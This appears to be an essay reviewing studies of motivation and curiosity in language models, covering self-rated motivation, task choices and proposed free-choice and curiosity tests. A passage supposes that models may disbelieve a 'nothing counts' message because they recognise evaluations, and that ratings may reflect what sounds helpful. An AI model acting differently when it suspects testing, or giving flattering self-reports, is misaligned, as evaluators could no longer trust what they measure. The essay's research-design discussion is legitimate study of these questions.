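Psychologists often measure intrinsic motivation by asking people about it. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) did the same with five models that are now old: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and small versions of Llama and Mistral. They wrote 1,305 tasks in 15 categories, from explaining code to counting to a billion, and asked each model to rate its motivation for each task from 0 to 100.

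The ratings were stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between the original ratings and those from a new session. Task category accounted for 68% of the variation, with high ratings for coding and low ones for repetitive work.

The researchers tested whether the ratings predict behaviour by giving the models 1,500 pairs of tasks and telling them to choose one task from each pair and do it. They stopped each model after it had chosen. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average. Even in the model with the weakest link between ratings and choices, the regression coefficient was above 0.016. If that is per rating point, as seems likely, the model would choose a task rated 50 points higher about 69% of the time.

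The ratings were less closely related to what the models did with a task once they had it. The table gives correlations averaged across the five models. Another language model judged effort and performance.

| Measure | Rating before the task | Rating after the task |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Overall performance | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Length of the answer | 0.18 | 0.30 |

A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 10% of the variation in effort. Ratings given after the task predict effort better, but by then the model could see its own answer. All of these correlations also compare different tasks. Counting to a billion gets a low rating and a poor answer, but the answer may be poor only because the task is impractical. Ability matters to the ratings too. When the models rated separate aspects of motivation, mastery and lack of fear formed one group, which predicted overall motivation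 alongside interest, challenge and value.

Nahum and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and adding a sentence before it. Two discouraging sentences lowered effort, performance and response length in all five models. Sentences meant to motivate, such as the offer of a $1,000 reward, reliably raised the ratings but had mixed effects on the work. The researchers take the results as causal evidence that motivation influences behaviour. But at least one of the discouraging sentences includes the words "there is no point in trying hard". A model that just follows instructions would also put in less effort after reading that, which is a simpler explanation for that sentence's effect.

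The comparison with people gives another reason for doubt. The researchers asked 162 participants how motivated a typical person, or a typical AI system, would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with expectations about people (0.47) than with those about AI systems (0.39). The models also gave a high rating to volunteering at an animal shelter, which they cannot do. They may have learned from human writing which activities people enjoy and repeated this in the first person.

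Nahum and colleagues claim only that the models *behave as if* they have motivation, and the link between ratings and choices supports this claim. It doesn't show whether the motivation is intrinsic. A model might rate coding highly because it was often rewarded for coding, or because enthusiasm sounds helpful. A tester could find out more by attaching points to both tasks in a choice, measuring how many points a model gives up to do the one it rates higher, and repeating the test on copies with different beliefs about the grader.

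### A free-choice period for a language model

The choice between two tasks also differs from the free-choice period in psychology, when participants no longer have to do anything. That condition is hard to create for a language model because the model does nothing until prompted, and almost any prompt can look like a request. If its only options are two tasks, picking one does not show that it prefers that task to doing nothing.

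In a closer equivalent, the model would finish a job in a software environment and then receive a message that the work is complete and nothing it does from now on will count. It could end the session at once or stay and use what is there, such as a simulated machine whose rules it doesn't know and another whose rules it has already learned. Spending more time on the unknown machine than on the familiar one would suggest that the model is interested in finding out how things work. The familiar machine is a control, because a model that simply tends to keep producing text would otherwise look curious.

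The model may not believe the message, since evaluations make up a large part of what models have been trained and tested on. Comparing copies of the model with opposite beliefs about what graders like would show how much this matters. The tester could then give the model an incentive to leave, such as points for ending the session early.

### Is sampling a form of curiosity?

Amayuelas and colleagues doubt that current language agents could pass such a test for the right reason, though their position paper includes no experiment. Their argument starts from the fact that a trained model's weights define a fixed function from the text so far to the probabilities of the next word. Drawing more varied samples, searching over several lines of reasoning or retrieving documents changes the function's input or what happens to its output, but not the function itself. An agent can therefore try many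 things without getting any better at predicting its environment.

They find the same confusion in methods named after curiosity. One trains models with a bonus for perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds its own answer. This rewards unusual answers, whether or not the agent learns anything about the world. But they accept WorldLLM as an example of what they mean. It keeps a list of hypotheses in ordinary language about how its environment responds, uses the hypotheses' prediction errors to help choose actions, and revises the list after seeing the results. For open-ended work, they also require the agent to choose for itself what to investigate, a requirement no current system fully meets.

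The fixed weights are weaker evidence than the title suggests. A model's predictions can improve during an episode because each observation becomes part of its input, as with any frozen policy that has memory. Amayuelas and colleagues accept this, but reply that the improvement doesn't guide what the agent does next and disappears when the text no longer fits in the context window. The first point is a claim about behaviour, which has to be tested on each model. They say the same about systems whose workings are hidden inside a network. Until someone tests these systems, curiosity "has not been demonstrated", which is different from being absent.

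They propose a behavioural test for each of their four basic requirements:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Predicts its environment | The agent states what an action will do, and the tester compares this with what happens |
| Learns from interaction | Its errors on new cases fall by more than those of an agent that did not see the observations |
| Acts in order to learn | Between actions of similar value for the task, it prefers the more informative one, until the tester removes its intrinsic signal |
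| Keeps what it learns | Its predictions stay accurate after its context is cleared, but not after its stored memory is cleared too |

The third test bears most directly on motives, but an ordinary language model has no separate intrinsic signal to remove. The tester would first have to find something inside the network that acts as one, as Pan and colleagues tried to do for uncertainty and empowerment. "Similar value for the task" is also hard to guarantee, since information that looks worthless now may be useful ten steps later.

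An agent could meet all four requirements and still explore only as a means to something else. A hired investigator predicts, learns, chooses revealing questions and remembers the answers, but may do it all for the fee. To find out whether a language model is different, we still need to test whether it will give something up for information it can't use, as in the two-door test.
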